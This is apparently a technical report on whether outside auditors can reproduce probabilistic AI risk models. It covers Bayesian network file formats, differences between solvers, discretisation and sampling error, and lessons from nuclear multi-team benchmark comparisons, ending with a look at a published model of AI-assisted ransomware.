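Converters approximate continuous quantities by dividing them into intervals, and the numerical error depends on those intervals. ProbModelXML records whether a boundary value belongs to the interval above or below it, while Netica's format does not. If the boundary between "moderate" and "severe" damage is $1 million, a loss of exactly $1 million could therefore be moderate in one program and severe in another. Such boundary values can be common enough to matter because experts who estimate damage tend to give round numbers.

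A converter can change a result without changing any probability table if it drops other information. In the attack model, the probability that the attacker got an exploit from an AI model is 0.2, and it rises to 0.321 after observing that an attack succeeded. ProbModelXML can store this observation with the network, but XMLBIF has no tag for it. A program that loads the converted file would therefore return 0.2, and the auditor might search the tables for an error without realizing that the observation is missing.

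CausalIQ's *XDSL Format I/O* advertises the library's full compatibility with GeNIe, but it also lists limited support for continuous variables and decision networks, and warns that some GeNIe extensions and layout details may not survive. The library writes variables and states in alphabetical order, so "low, medium, high" becomes "high, low, medium". This is harmless if the probabilities move with their labels, but an auditor can no longer compare the old and new files line by line. If the probabilities in a file don't add up to 1, the library stops reading it and reports an error, unless the user asks it to correct them. The error is more useful for an audit, because a correction changes the developer's table.

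### How many published networks can someone rebuild?

An exchange format helps only if the developer releases a complete network. The R package bnRep is the largest collection of networks from academic papers. In *bnRep*, Leonelli (2024) reports 214 networks from more than 150 publications, most of them from 2020 or later. The October 2025 release, *A Repository of Bayesian Networks from the Academic Literature* (Leonelli, 2025), lists 224. Leonelli reports that three other repositories hold 31, 75 and 46 networks.

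These figures show that outsiders can obtain a complete network for well over a hundred papers, but not how often an attempt succeeds. Leonelli collected the networks from recent literature in many fields but gives no search procedure and no count of papers that lacked the necessary numbers. Leonelli's *overview* also invites other researchers to submit a network with a documentation file and the details for a summary table, which favours papers whose authors still have a working file. Leonelli doesn't report how many of the networks reproduce the results in the original papers.

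Transfer out of the bnRep collection is limited as well, because some of its networks have continuous variables, which BIF can't hold. Leonelli says that bnlearn's export functions let users move models to nearly all other Bayesian network software, and names BIF and NET as example formats.

*A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to measuring how often a published network can be rebuilt. It searched medical databases for papers from 2012 to 2018 and reviewed 123 that met its criteria. Only 53% showed the complete network, and 28% described the variables and their states. Some probabilities appeared in 27%, but only seven papers (about 6%) listed them all. For the other 94% or so, a reader could not have rebuilt the network with its original probabilities from the paper alone. In 35% of cases, the researchers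 either didn't name their software or had written their own.

Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, found better reporting when they tried a checklist on 15 papers. About 70% of the papers defined their variables in a dictionary, and most gave the probabilities in some form, though few provided the model online. This is much weaker evidence, because the sample is small and five of the papers came from a set, including some of the researchers' own work, that had been used to design the checklist. Giving the probabilities in some form is also a lower standard than listing them in full. Reporting may have improved since 2018, but the two studies differ too much to show that it has.

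The healthcare figures may also be too pessimistic for AI risk models. Most of the healthcare networks took their probabilities from data, while AI risk models rely more on experts, who can't fill in thousands of rows, so the tables they complete by hand are usually short enough to publish. But the healthcare papers were especially poor at describing how experts had supplied the numbers, and only three did so in depth. A reader could copy such a table and still be unable to re-estimate its probabilities in the same way.

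Large networks need to be shared as files because they have too many parameters, the separate numbers that fill their probability tables, to print in a paper. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) lists the sizes of 14 benchmark networks. The smaller ones, such as Asia, with eight variables and 18 parameters, would fit on a page. Mildew has only 35 variables but 540,150 parameters, because some variables have many states and several parents.

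People who start from the same public file may still use different numbers. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) generates artificial data from 26 networks in public repositories. Some variables would have had the same value in every generated case, so the researchers changed 12 probability tables in `corical`, a bnRep network about the risks and benefits of vaccines, six in `water` and two in `barley`. They disclose the changes, but anyone who downloads `corical` from bnRep to reproduce their data will start from different probabilities.

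## When do Bayesian network tools give different answers?

Once two exact solvers have loaded the same discrete network, their answers should differ only by rounding. Larger differences can arise when a network has continuous variables, when programs estimate by sampling, when the evidence is uncertain, or when programs learn probabilities from data.

### Exact inference

Variable elimination is a simple method of exact inference. It removes one variable at a time by adding up the probabilities over that variable's states. For the five-event attack model, with every probability at 0.2, the steps could be:

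1. Remove A1, an exploit from an AI model. The probability that the attacker has an exploit is now 1 if the attacker buys one (A2) and 0.2 if not.
2. Remove A2. The probability of an exploit is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.
3. Remove B1 and B2 in the same way. The probability of access is also 0.36.
4. Remove `exploit`. Without an insider, the attack now succeeds with probability 0.36 if the attacker has access and 0 if not.
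5. Remove `access`. Without an insider, the attack succeeds with probability 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.1296.
6. Remove C, the insider. The attack succeeds with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1296 = 0.30368.

As with decision diagrams, the order affects the amount of work but not the answer. With this order, the largest table has 16 entries. If the program removed `exploit` first, it would need to combine six variables in a table with 64 entries.

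Many programs use a junction tree instead, which groups the variables into overlapping clusters. *Modelling dependable systems using hybrid Bayesian networks* (Neil, Tailor and colleagues, 2007) explains that the program then gets the exact probability of each variable from a series of small calculations on these clusters. Rounding usually affects only the last few of about 15 digits, so if one program returns 0.30368 and another 0.30371, the auditor should look for a cause other than rounding.

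One possible cause is a typing error that a program accepts. According to Uusitalo's *Introduction to Hugin Software (with Exercises)* (2006), Hugin accepts numbers that don't add up to 1 and still treats them as probabilities when it runs the model. If someone enters 0.2 and 0.9 for A1 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, and the program rescales them in proportion, A1 gets a probability of 0.182 and the result falls to 0.2995.

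### A fault tree as a Bayesian network

An auditor can use a Bayesian network program to check a fault-tree solver. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, give rules for the translation:

- Each basic event becomes a variable without parents. If the same event appears in several places in the tree, it still becomes only one variable.
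- Each AND or OR gate becomes a variable with a table of zeros and ones, whose parents are the gate's inputs.
- The table for a "k out of n" gate gives probability 1 if at least k parents are true.

The translated attack model must return 0.30368. This is a good check on a fault-tree solver because exact inference uses neither a cutoff nor the rare-event approximation. However, the translated model will repeat any mistake in the tree itself.

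The five-event model doesn't test the rule about repeated events, because each event appears only once. The version with a single criminal seller is a better test, because the seller appears under two gates in the tree but must become one variable in the network. The correct network returns 0.3856. If a converter creates two variables instead, the network returns 0.30368, and the auditor might take this familiar number as a sign that the conversion worked.

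Portinale and Bobbio apply their rules to an industrial controller with three processing channels, two power supplies and a voter, a device that compares the channels' outputs. The probability that the controller has failed after 400,000 hours of operation is 0.22053. The probabilities of the 11 most likely of its 59 minimal cut sets already add up to 0.232, so a solver that used the rare-event approximation, which sums the probabilities of all the cut sets, would return too high a value.

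The paper doesn't list separate results from a fault-tree program and a network program, but its figures allow a check. A broken voter is enough to stop the controller, so the probability that the voter is broken, given that the controller has failed, should be the voter's failure probability divided by the controller's. That is 0.02605 / 0.22053 = 0.11812, which matches the value the paper reports from the network.

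The network also helps with diagnosis. Before any failure, a digital input unit is slightly more likely to be broken than an output unit (0.106 against 0.093). After the controller fails, the output unit is more likely to be broken (0.204 against 0.172), because the inputs have more backup. Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees*, make the same case for the method using a multiprocessor system. They stress that a network can also include dependencies between components that an ordinary fault tree assumes do not exist.

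The network matches the fault tree exactly only if it keeps fixed probabilities. Marquez, Neil and Fenton use continuous variables in *A new Bayesian Network approach to Reliability modelling*, and accept approximate solutions so that their method can also handle systems whose behaviour changes over time.

### How intervals change the answer

Most programs can't solve a network with arbitrary continuous variables exactly. One remedy is discretisation, which replaces a continuous quantity with a finite set of intervals.

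Suppose an attack reaches a share X of a company's computers and destroys a share Y of the files on each. If every computer holds the same number of files, the company loses a share XY of its files. X and Y are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The exact probability that the company loses more than half its files is (1 − ln 2) / 2, or about 0.153.

Suppose a program divides the ranges of X and Y into two equal intervals each and represents every interval by its midpoint, 0.25 or 0.75. Only one of the four equally likely combinations has a product above 0.5 (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625), so the program returns 0.25, which is 63% too high. With four intervals each, three of the 16 combinations have a product above 0.5, and the program returns 0.1875.

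| Intervals per variable | Calculated probability | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | +63% |
| 3 | 0.111 | −28% |
| 4 | 0.1875 | +22% |
| 8 | 0.156 | +2% |
| 16 | 0.160 | +4% |
| Exact | 0.153 | |

Using more intervals doesn't always make the answer more accurate. The error with 16 intervals is more than twice the error with eight, because a few combinations fall just above the threshold of 0.5. An auditor who doubles the number of intervals once and sees little change can't conclude that the result has converged.

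Two programs can also disagree when they use the same intervals. With two intervals, the company can lose more than half its files only in the combination where X and Y both exceed 0.5. A program could test many points in that combination, find that XY exceeds 0.5 at 61.4% of them, and return the correct answer, 0.25 × 0.614 = 0.153.

That program would still give a wrong answer if the analyst entered an observation. If investigators find that the attack reached 90% of the computers, the probability of losing more than half the files is 0.444, because Y must exceed 0.556. But the program records only that X lies in its upper interval and returns 0.307. The program that uses midpoints returns 0.5.

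### Intervals that adapt

Programs with static discretisation keep the same intervals whatever the analyst observes. Narrower intervals are more accurate but soon need too much memory. If a variable has three continuous parents and the analyst divides all four variables into ten intervals each, the variable's probability table has 10,000 entries. With 50 intervals each, it has 6.25 million.

Kozlov and Koller (1997), in *Nonuniform Dynamic Discretization in Hybrid Networks*, proposed using narrow intervals only where they improve accuracy. Their method also adjusted the intervals to the evidence, but it needed special data structures. Neil and colleagues developed a simpler version that works with an ordinary solver for discrete networks, and built it into the commercial program AgenaRisk. It works roughly as follows:

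1. Divide each continuous variable into a few intervals. If the analyst has observed a value, put a very narrow interval around it.
2. Fill in the probability tables and solve the discrete network.
3. Estimate how much information each interval loses, and split the worst interval of each unobserved variable in half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimated loss is small enough.

The loss is the difference between the true distribution and its stepped approximation. If f(x) is the true probability density and m is its average over an interval, that interval adds the integral of f(x) ln(f(x)/m) over its length to the loss.

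For a variable between 0 and 1 whose density rises in a straight line, f(x) = 2x, the loss with a single interval is 0.193. Splitting the interval in the middle reduces the total to 0.062, with 0.048 from the lower half and 0.014 from the upper half. The next split should therefore be in the lower half, even though the upper half contains three quarters of the probability. In practice, the true density is unknown, so the program has to estimate an upper limit on each loss from the heights of neighbouring intervals.

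Langseth, Marquez and Neil, in *Fast approximate inference in hybrid Bayesian networks using dynamic discretisation*, looked for models that would defeat this algorithm. In one, X is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and Y follows a normal distribution around X with a standard deviation of 0.1. A set of steps represents X's flat density exactly, so the algorithm never splits the initial intervals for X and fails to represent the link between the two variables. Observing that Y is 0.1 should imply that X is close to 0.1, but the unmodified algorithm doesn't show this. Langseth and colleagues fixed the problem by making the algorithm keep splitting the most probable interval.

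The second difficult model has a variable with a standard deviation of 100,000 and another that follows it with a standard deviation of 0.001. The plain algorithm checked eight points in each interval and produced a distribution far from the correct one. Checking up to 16 points and temporarily smoothing the narrow distribution brought the result close to correct. An AI risk model could have a similar structure if it adds up losses that range from thousands to billions of dollars, because the parts almost exactly determine the total.

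Langseth and colleagues found that the algorithm used too few intervals in the tails of a normal distribution. This is a concern for risk analysis because the tails contain the largest losses.

### What current programs do

The choice of program often determines the method. *A Review of Inference Algorithms for Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (Salmerón, Rumí and colleagues, 2018) lists 15 software products that can solve networks with both discrete and continuous variables. Three discretise the continuous variables, four use conditional Gaussian distributions (normal distributions whose parameters depend on the discrete variables), and four accept almost any distribution and rely mainly on sampling. The other four use more specialised distributions.

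| Program | Treatment of continuous variables |
|---|---|
| AgenaRisk | Intervals that adapt to the model and the evidence |
| BayesiaLab | Intervals |
| Hugin | Normal distributions, or intervals that the user sets |
| Netica | Intervals that the user sets |
| GeNIe | Sampling, or automatic intervals |
| Analytica | Sampling |
| pyAgrum | Many narrow states |

Hugin restricts the use of normal distributions. Uusitalo's tutorial, last updated in 2022, quotes the manual's rules that a continuous variable can't be the parent of a discrete one and can't appear in a network with decisions or utilities. A developer who wants a yes-or-no variable for "damage exceeds $1 million" must therefore divide the damage into intervals. A normal distribution also fits damage poorly because it allows negative values. With a mean and standard deviation of $1 million each, it gives a 16% chance that damage is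 below zero.

pyAgrum, the Python version of the aGrUM library, takes a more direct approach. One of its examples approximates a continuous variable with 200 discrete states. This can be very accurate for a few variables, but a table for one such variable with two such parents would need eight million entries.

A developer who moves a model from AgenaRisk to Netica has to choose a fixed set of intervals. The intervals from AgenaRisk's last run are fitted to the evidence in that run. If the developer exports them and the auditor then enters a different observation, those intervals may be too wide where finer ones are needed.

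### Sampling and random seeds

Monte Carlo sampling avoids intervals but introduces random error. If the true probability is p and the program makes n independent draws, the standard error of its estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a probability of 1% and 10,000 draws, this is 0.000995, or about 10% of the value being estimated. Reducing the standard error to 1% of that value takes 990,000 draws, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws.

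Rarer events need many more draws. If the true probability is one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 draws has a 37% chance of never producing the event.

Evidence makes sampling harder. The simplest method discards every draw that contradicts the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 draws remain. Other methods weight the draws or make each draw depend on the one before. Neil and colleagues note that it is hard to construct dependent draws that move quickly through the whole range of possibilities. If 10,000 dependent draws contain only as much information as 500 independent ones, the standard error for a 1% probability is about 45% of that probability instead of 10%.

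A random seed is the number from which a program generates its sequence of apparently random numbers. If a developer saves the seed, an auditor who reruns the file in the same version of the same program can usually get exactly the same result. Any difference then points to a change in the file, the settings or the software.

Reusing the seed rarely helps when transferring a model to another program, because that program may generate different numbers from the same seed or use them in a different order. Suppose both programs generate 0.15, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.91, and an event occurs if its number is below 0.2. If the first program assigns the numbers to C, A1, A2, B1 and B2, the insider acts and the attack succeeds. If the second assigns them to A1, A2, B1, B2 and C, the attacker has an exploit but no access, so the attack fails. Both programs are correct, and their averages will converge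 over many draws, but the individual draws won't match.

Saving the seed doesn't show that the developer's result is typical. A developer could try ten seeds and report the lowest answer. If the true probability is 1% and each run uses 10,000 draws, the lowest of ten results would be about 0.85% on average. An auditor should therefore rerun the model with several new seeds as well as the saved one.

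### Uncertain evidence

Programs can also interpret the same observation differently. Suppose an investigator does not yet know whether an attempted attack succeeded, and enters "0.7" as evidence that the attacker got an exploit from an AI model (A1). This could mean that the probability of A1 is now 0.7, in which case the probability that the attack succeeded rises from 0.30368 to 0.419.

The number could also describe the strength of the evidence, meaning that the investigator would see it with probability 0.7 if A1 had occurred and 0.3 if not. The program then has to combine it with the original probability of 0.2:

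0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.368

Under this reading, the probability that the attack succeeded is 0.342. The investigator may have meant either reading, so the documentation has to specify which. An auditor can find out how a program interprets such evidence by entering 0.5 for A1. If the program treats the number as the strength of the evidence, the result stays at 0.30368, because the evidence favours neither state of A1. If it treats the number as the new probability of A1, the result becomes 0.3728.

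The result can also depend on the order in which the analyst enters evidence. If the analyst sets a new probability for one variable and then for a related one, the second step can change the first probability. Order does not matter when the analyst instead enters the strength of each independent piece of evidence.

### Probabilities learned from data

When a program learns its tables from data, the auditor can get different probabilities even with the same network and data. If two out of ten phishing attempts succeed, a program that uses the observed frequency sets B1 to 0.2. Another may add one success and one failure to the counts, so that no probability is zero, and set B1 to 3/12 = 0.25. This raises the result for the attack model from 0.30368 to 0.3152.

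Some methods also give old cases less weight, which is called fading. Olesen, Jensen and colleagues describe a way to update a network as new cases arrive, which includes fading and a heuristic for cases in which some parents are unknown. In a simple form of fading, each new case might reduce the weight of all earlier ones by 10%. B1 would then be 0.29 if the two successes were the last of the ten attempts and 0.13 if they were the first, so the auditor would need the order of the cases as well as the totals.

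Learning from continuous data combines this problem with discretisation. In one example, pyAgrum divides the range between the smallest and largest observed values into five equal intervals. If a company's losses range from zero to $10 million, each interval is $2 million wide. If the auditor's data include an additional loss, of $100 million, each interval becomes $20 million wide, and all the earlier losses fall into the lowest one. pyAgrum prints a summary of the method and the number of intervals for each variable, which a developer could save with the model.

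### Published comparisons

Neil and colleagues compared AgenaRisk with an exact calculation. Their model estimates the failure rate of a machine that failed five times in 2,000 hours, with almost no prior information. After 50 iterations, AgenaRisk gave a mean of 0.00249 failures per hour, 0.4% below the exact answer of 0.0025. However, this is an easy test with only a few variables and a smooth distribution.

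They also report a probability of 0.244 that the machine will survive for 600 hours, but give no exact value for comparison. A hand calculation gives 0.269. Their model probably calculates the probability that the machine's mean time between failures exceeds 600 hours instead. The exact value for that is 0.243, so AgenaRisk probably solved the model well. But an auditor who rebuilt the model from the description might blame the 10% gap between 0.244 and 0.269 on discretisation.

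Wang, Neil and Fenton (2019), in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, ran a test closer to AI misuse. They took a model of cyber losses from Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a popular method that combines the frequency of loss events with their size, and solved it in three ways. The first was the standard FAIR calculation, which interpolates between stored simulation results. The second was a Bayesian network, and the third was a direct Monte Carlo simulation with a million draws, which served as the reference.

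The standard calculation and the network were generally consistent with the reference. The network was more accurate in some cases, especially when the frequency of loss events had a long tail. FAIR accepts only triangular distributions as inputs, which can't represent a long tail well. The network's advantage in those cases may therefore reflect FAIR's restrictions more than the accuracy of Bayesian network solvers.

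The test also has little power to detect differences in the most extreme losses. Wang, Neil and Fenton compared 1,000 samples from the standard calculation with 1,000 from the network, so only about ten samples from each lay in the top 1%. Neil and Fenton also worked for Agena, the company behind AgenaRisk, as did several of the researchers on the failure-rate test. This doesn't invalidate the results, but an independent repetition would be more convincing.

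Both studies compare methods of calculation, but neither loads one network file into two Bayesian network packages, so they can't show how often the packages would disagree after a transfer. An auditor can measure this directly for discrete networks with the attack model and its single-seller version. For continuous networks, the share of lost files provides a similar test, whose exact answers are 0.153 before the observation about the computers and 0.444 after it.

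## How close do independent teams come when they rebuild a model from documents?

An auditor who has only the developer's documents must build a new model. Its result can differ from the developer's because of the logic, the data (probabilities and rates) or the software, including its settings and any limits on what it can represent.

### Dividing a disagreement into its causes

Analysts can separate these causes by having teams share one thing at a time. Suppose one team solves the five-event attack model exactly at p = 0.2 and gets 0.304. A second team uses the version with a single criminal seller, gives every event a probability of 0.3, and adds up the cut set probabilities. It gets 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.69, which is 0.386 higher than the first team's result.

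If the second team adopts the first team's tree, its result falls to 0.66, and if it then adopts the first team's inputs, the result falls to 0.36. If it adopts the inputs before the tree, the result falls first to 0.44 and then to 0.36. In either case, using an exact solver removes the remaining difference between the two teams' results.

| Cause | Part of the gap if the teams share the tree first | Part of the gap if they share the inputs first |
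|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Data | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Software | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Both orders are equally correct. The assumption about the seller matters less when the probabilities are higher, so an auditor who reports how much of a disagreement came from logic should also report the order of the steps.

### Six models of one protection system

The most detailed recent comparison is the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024), which the agency's safety committee approved in 2021. "Digital I&C" stands for digital instrumentation and control, the computers that monitor a reactor and start its safety systems. Six organisations modelled the same imaginary plant, a simplified boiling water reactor that loses its main feedwater supply. Two more, from Switzerland and the United Kingdom, coordinated the work and helped interpret the results.

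The plant's protection system has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two subsystems. Each subsystem starts a safety system when at least two of the four divisions call for it.

In January 2019 the teams agreed to use one model of the pumps, valves and other mechanical parts, so that these would not cause differences in the results. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's appendices, the French utility EDF supplied this model, including the event tree. It contained a placeholder for each safety signal, and the other teams replaced these placeholders with their own fault trees. The teams also received the same failure rates, test intervals and recommended groupings of components that could fail from a common cause, though some teams departed from the recommended parameters.

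Each team built its own model of the protection system. EDF and the Finnish institute VTT combined many failures into a few events and calculated their probabilities in spreadsheets. The Korean institute KAERI, the Dutch consultancy NRG and the Czech institute ÚJV modelled individual hardware and software failures explicitly. The German institute GRS chose a level of detail in between. Four teams used RiskSpectrum, while KAERI and VTT used their own programs.

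The table's protection system column is the total minus 50.8 per million years, which is the shared mechanical model's contribution for every team. The last column gives the probability that the reactor shutdown signal fails.

| Team | Program | Basic events | Core damage per million years | Due to the protection system | Shutdown signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | RiskSpectrum | 64 | 63.3 | 12.5 | 0.000250 |
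| GRS | RiskSpectrum | 460 | 66.8 | 16.0 | 0.000321 |
| KAERI | AIMS-PSA | 2,664 | 62.8 | 12.0 | 0.000238 |
| NRG | RiskSpectrum | 5,546 | 77.8 | 27.0 | 0.000540 |
| ÚJV | RiskSpectrum | 5,857 | 73.0 | 22.2 | 0.000450 |
| VTT | FinPSA | 72 | 63.2 | 12.4 | 0.000237 |

The highest total is only 24% above the lowest, but this understates how much the teams differed, because 65% to 81% of each total comes from the part they shared. For the part they built themselves, the highest figure is 2.25 times the lowest. The failure probabilities of the three safety signals the teams compared also differ by factors of 2.3 to 2.4.

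The amount of detail in the models explains little of the differences between the teams' results. EDF's model has 64 basic events and KAERI's has 2,664, yet their totals differ by less than 1%. An auditor may therefore be able to check a large model with a much smaller one. But the small models depended on detailed analysis outside the main model, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency stresses that a simplified model requires the same understanding of the system as a detailed one.

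### Where the differences came from

The teams examined the 100 most important cut sets in each model and estimated how much each modelling choice changed the core damage frequency. The classification in the last column is an interpretation, because some choices involve more than one cause.

| Choice | Team | Effect per million years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workaround for a group of 16 components | NRG, ÚJV | +15.2 | Software |
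| Simplified common-cause factor for hardware | GRS | +11.5 | Logic |
| The same factor for software failures | GRS | −7.45 | Logic |
| Software failure probabilities read as totals | ÚJV | −5.0 | Data |
| Rounding up to cover omitted combinations | EDF | +0.4 | Logic |
| A 10% margin for the same purpose | VTT | +0.28 | Logic |
| Common-cause factor of 0.9 instead of 1 | NRG | −0.25 | Data |

The largest effect came from 16 identical modules that read the sensors. Modelling every combination of failures among them would take 65,535 events. NRG and ÚJV used a feature of RiskSpectrum that puts every combination of four or more failures into a single event. This is too pessimistic, because if the four failed modules are all in one division, the other three divisions can still start the safety systems. The two teams obtained a probability of 0.00033 for these shared failures. EDF and VTT sorted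 the combinations in spreadsheets and obtained 0.000026, about 13 times lower.

This is only partly a software effect. RiskSpectrum's limit created the problem, but analysts chose how to get around it, and EDF avoided it while using the same program. The solvers contributed very little to the differences. All teams used cutoffs below 10⁻¹², and after correction for the choices in the table, the totals from three different programs lie between 62.8 and 62.9.

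ÚJV's lower software figures came from a different reading of the same input. The other teams applied the stated failure probability of 0.0001 to each part of the protection system that runs application software. ÚJV took 0.0001 as the total for a subsystem and divided it between two parts, and it treated the operating software similarly. The same ambiguity could arise in the attack model if a document gives "0.2" as the probability of getting access. The attack succeeds with probability 0.304 if 0.2 applies to each of the two routes, and 0.258 if it is the total for both.

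GRS combined hardware and software failures before it considered common causes, and then applied a single common-cause factor of 0.042 to the combined failures. This was too high for hardware, because the factor described two out of eight components failing together and GRS applied it to the failure of the whole group. For software, it was much lower than in most other teams' models, which effectively used a factor of 1 by assuming that identical copies always fail together. The two differences partly cancelled, so GRS's total was only about 6% above KAERI's.

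The teams disagreed much more about what caused the risk than about its total. Software accounted for 66–70% of the probability of losing the protection system in the models from EDF, KAERI and VTT, but for less than 4% in the model from GRS. Two models with nearly the same core damage frequency would therefore lead a manager to opposite choices between better software and more reliable hardware. The teams also varied the software failure probabilities over several orders of magnitude, and GRS's results responded differently from the others. An auditor can run the same test by changing an input in both the original and rebuilt models and checking whether their results change in the same way.

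Correcting the largest effect would not have brought the teams' results closer in relative terms, because some effects cancelled each other out. Without the workaround for the 16 modules, ÚJV's figure for the protection system would have been 7.0 per million years and GRS's would still have been 16.0. The highest figure would then have been 2.3 times the lowest, slightly more than with the workaround.

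The teams' final results agreed within 1% after they had seen each other's models and adjusted their own results, taking the most common choice as the reference in each case. This shows that they could explain their differences, which is valuable in an audit, but an auditor working alone should expect a first result more like the unadjusted ones.

### The Ispra exercises

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised similar comparisons at Ispra in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of them, on systems reliability, common cause failures, human reliability and sequences of events. Amendola led the first, which tested fault trees, a method many analysts already considered well established.

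The Joint Research Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988) attributes a significant part of the spread in the first two exercises to different assumptions, subjective judgement and "implicit procedures", the unwritten habits of analysts. This fits the later findings on digital systems. But the progress report gives no figures for the spread and does not separate differences in logic from differences in data, so it can't show how much closer the teams came once they shared a fault tree or failure rates.

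The Joint Research Centre hoped to reduce the variation between analysts with a program called STARS, which would help them identify hazards and construct fault trees from a shared knowledge base about equipment and substances. But sharing a program would also make a rebuild less useful as a check, because if the knowledge base lacks a certain kind of failure, a developer and an auditor who both rely on it will both leave that failure out of their models.

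*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the second exercise, in which ten teams studied common cause failures in the backup feedwater system of the German reactor at Grohnde. A contractor's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns of two errors that can make results extremely pessimistic when analysts apply data from one system to another with a different number of backups. To see how this could happen, suppose pumps fail with probability 0.01, and in plants with two pumps, 10% of these failures affect both. An analyst who applies the 10% to a plant with four pumps, and assumes that a shared failure always stops all four, gets a probability of 0.001 that all four fail together. If only a tenth of the shared failures affect all four, the correct figure is 0.0001.

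The human reliability exercise was larger, with 15 teams from 11 countries (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise*).

By 1987, the Joint Research Centre was also preparing an exercise in which teams would analyse an ammonia storage facility at an imaginary site from its documentation. This was closer to a full rebuild than the later work on digital systems, because the teams had to identify the possible accidents before estimating their frequencies and consequences. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* describes a later European project whose partners also analysed a reference chemical plant. The project aimed to find out how uncertainties in the analyses could affect decisions as well as results.

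### Why good documents are not enough

The six teams in the digital study had to revise the plant description several times because they disagreed about how the system behaves in normal operation and after partial failures, which components belong in a common cause group, and what the data mean. They found that design documents usually describe how a system should work, while a risk analyst needs to know how it can fail. Analysts normally learn this by talking to the engineers and operators.

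Two correct models can give different results if a boundary is left unstated. The teams agreed not to model operators starting safety systems by hand. Suppose an auditor doesn't know this and assumes that operators could do so successfully in 90% of the cases where the protection system fails. KAERI's figure for the protection system would fall from 12.0 to 1.2 per million years, and its total from 62.8 to 52.0.

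Success criteria, the minimum that must work for a system to do its job, are just as easy to misread. In the protection system, "2-out-of-4" means two working divisions are enough, so a signal is lost only if at least three fail. But a "2-out-of-4" gate in a fault tree usually means any two failures cause the top event. If each division fails independently with probability 0.01, the correct probability of losing the signal is about 0.000004. An analyst who copies "2-out-of-4" from the design document into the fault tree gets 0.00059, about 150 times the correct value.

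Assumptions about common-cause failures had an even larger effect. In the main comparison, the teams assumed that the two subsystems in each division used identical components, which could therefore fail together. When they modelled a second version of the plant in which the subsystems had no such failures in common, the probability that the shutdown signal fails dropped by a factor of about 700 to 3,800, depending on the team. An auditor who guessed the wrong version could therefore make an error hundreds of times larger than the differences between the teams.

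The teams also disagreed about fault detection, and this affected the second version more than the first. KAERI and NRG assumed that a test that detects a fault in one subsystem will detect the same fault in the other, while the other four teams treated the two detections as independent. The difference hardly mattered in the first version, where common causes dominated the result, but it became important in the second, where they were gone. Together with ÚJV's lower software figures, it helps to explain why the highest failure probability for the shutdown signal was 2.8 times the lowest in the second version. The core damage frequencies did not reflect this spread, as they all lay between 50.8 and 51.0 per million years.

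Four teams modelled how the voting rule changes after the system detects a fault, and two did not. This difference in logic changed the results very little, because the plant description assumed that detected faults are repaired within eight hours. An auditor who isn't sure whether a detail matters can add it to the model and see whether the result changes.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

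These exercises compared new models with each other. None tested whether outsiders could reproduce a developer's existing figure from the documents alone, so they give only an indirect estimate of how often a rebuild would succeed.

The digital study also removed several sources of disagreement by supplying the failure data, examining only one initiating event, and letting the teams discuss the system at length. For AI risk models, the data may be the largest source of disagreement, because records are scarce and experts' estimates vary widely. The factor of 2.3 between teams that used the same data therefore probably understates how much re-estimates of AI models would differ, though it is a fairer guide to rebuilds.

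The nuclear teams could also rely on drawings of a system that stayed the same while they analysed it. AI harm pathways include attackers, markets and defenders that react to each other. In the attack model, preventing the AI model from producing working exploits lowers the probability of a successful attack from 0.304 to 0.258. But if attackers then turn to the market and the chance of buying an exploit rises from 0.2 to 0.36, the probability of a successful attack returns to 0.304. Two auditors could agree on every documented gate and input and still disagree about this reaction, unless the developer had stated an assumption about it.

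AI risk models are smaller, so they contain fewer details to misread. The findings about ambiguous inputs, boundaries and common causes should carry over well, since these problems come more from how people describe models than from reactor physics. An AI developer's description of a safeguard may well have the same weakness as a reactor's design documents if it explains what the safeguard should block but not how it could fail.

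## Could an outsider rerun the AI risk models published so far?

An outsider with a calculator can reproduce the simplest figure in one of the most detailed public AI risk models. The simulated figures behind the model's main conclusions are much harder to check because they depend on individual experts' answers that the paper doesn't include.

The model is one of nine on AI-assisted cyber attacks that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led the project. The model covers ransomware attacks on small companies. In its scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, steals and encrypts the company's data, and demands a ransom.

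### How the calculation works

Each model calculates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the attack's steps. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, supplies the steps, and experts estimate the chance of each one assuming that the previous one succeeded. Because the ransomware attack needs every step, its logic is a single AND gate with one minimal cut set. The rare-event approximation, the min-cut upper bound and an exact solver would therefore all return the same probability, so an auditor can ignore most of the reasons why fault-tree solvers give different results. The drawback is that the network gives only the chance that the whole attack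 succeeds, and not, for example, the chance that one step succeeds if another has failed.

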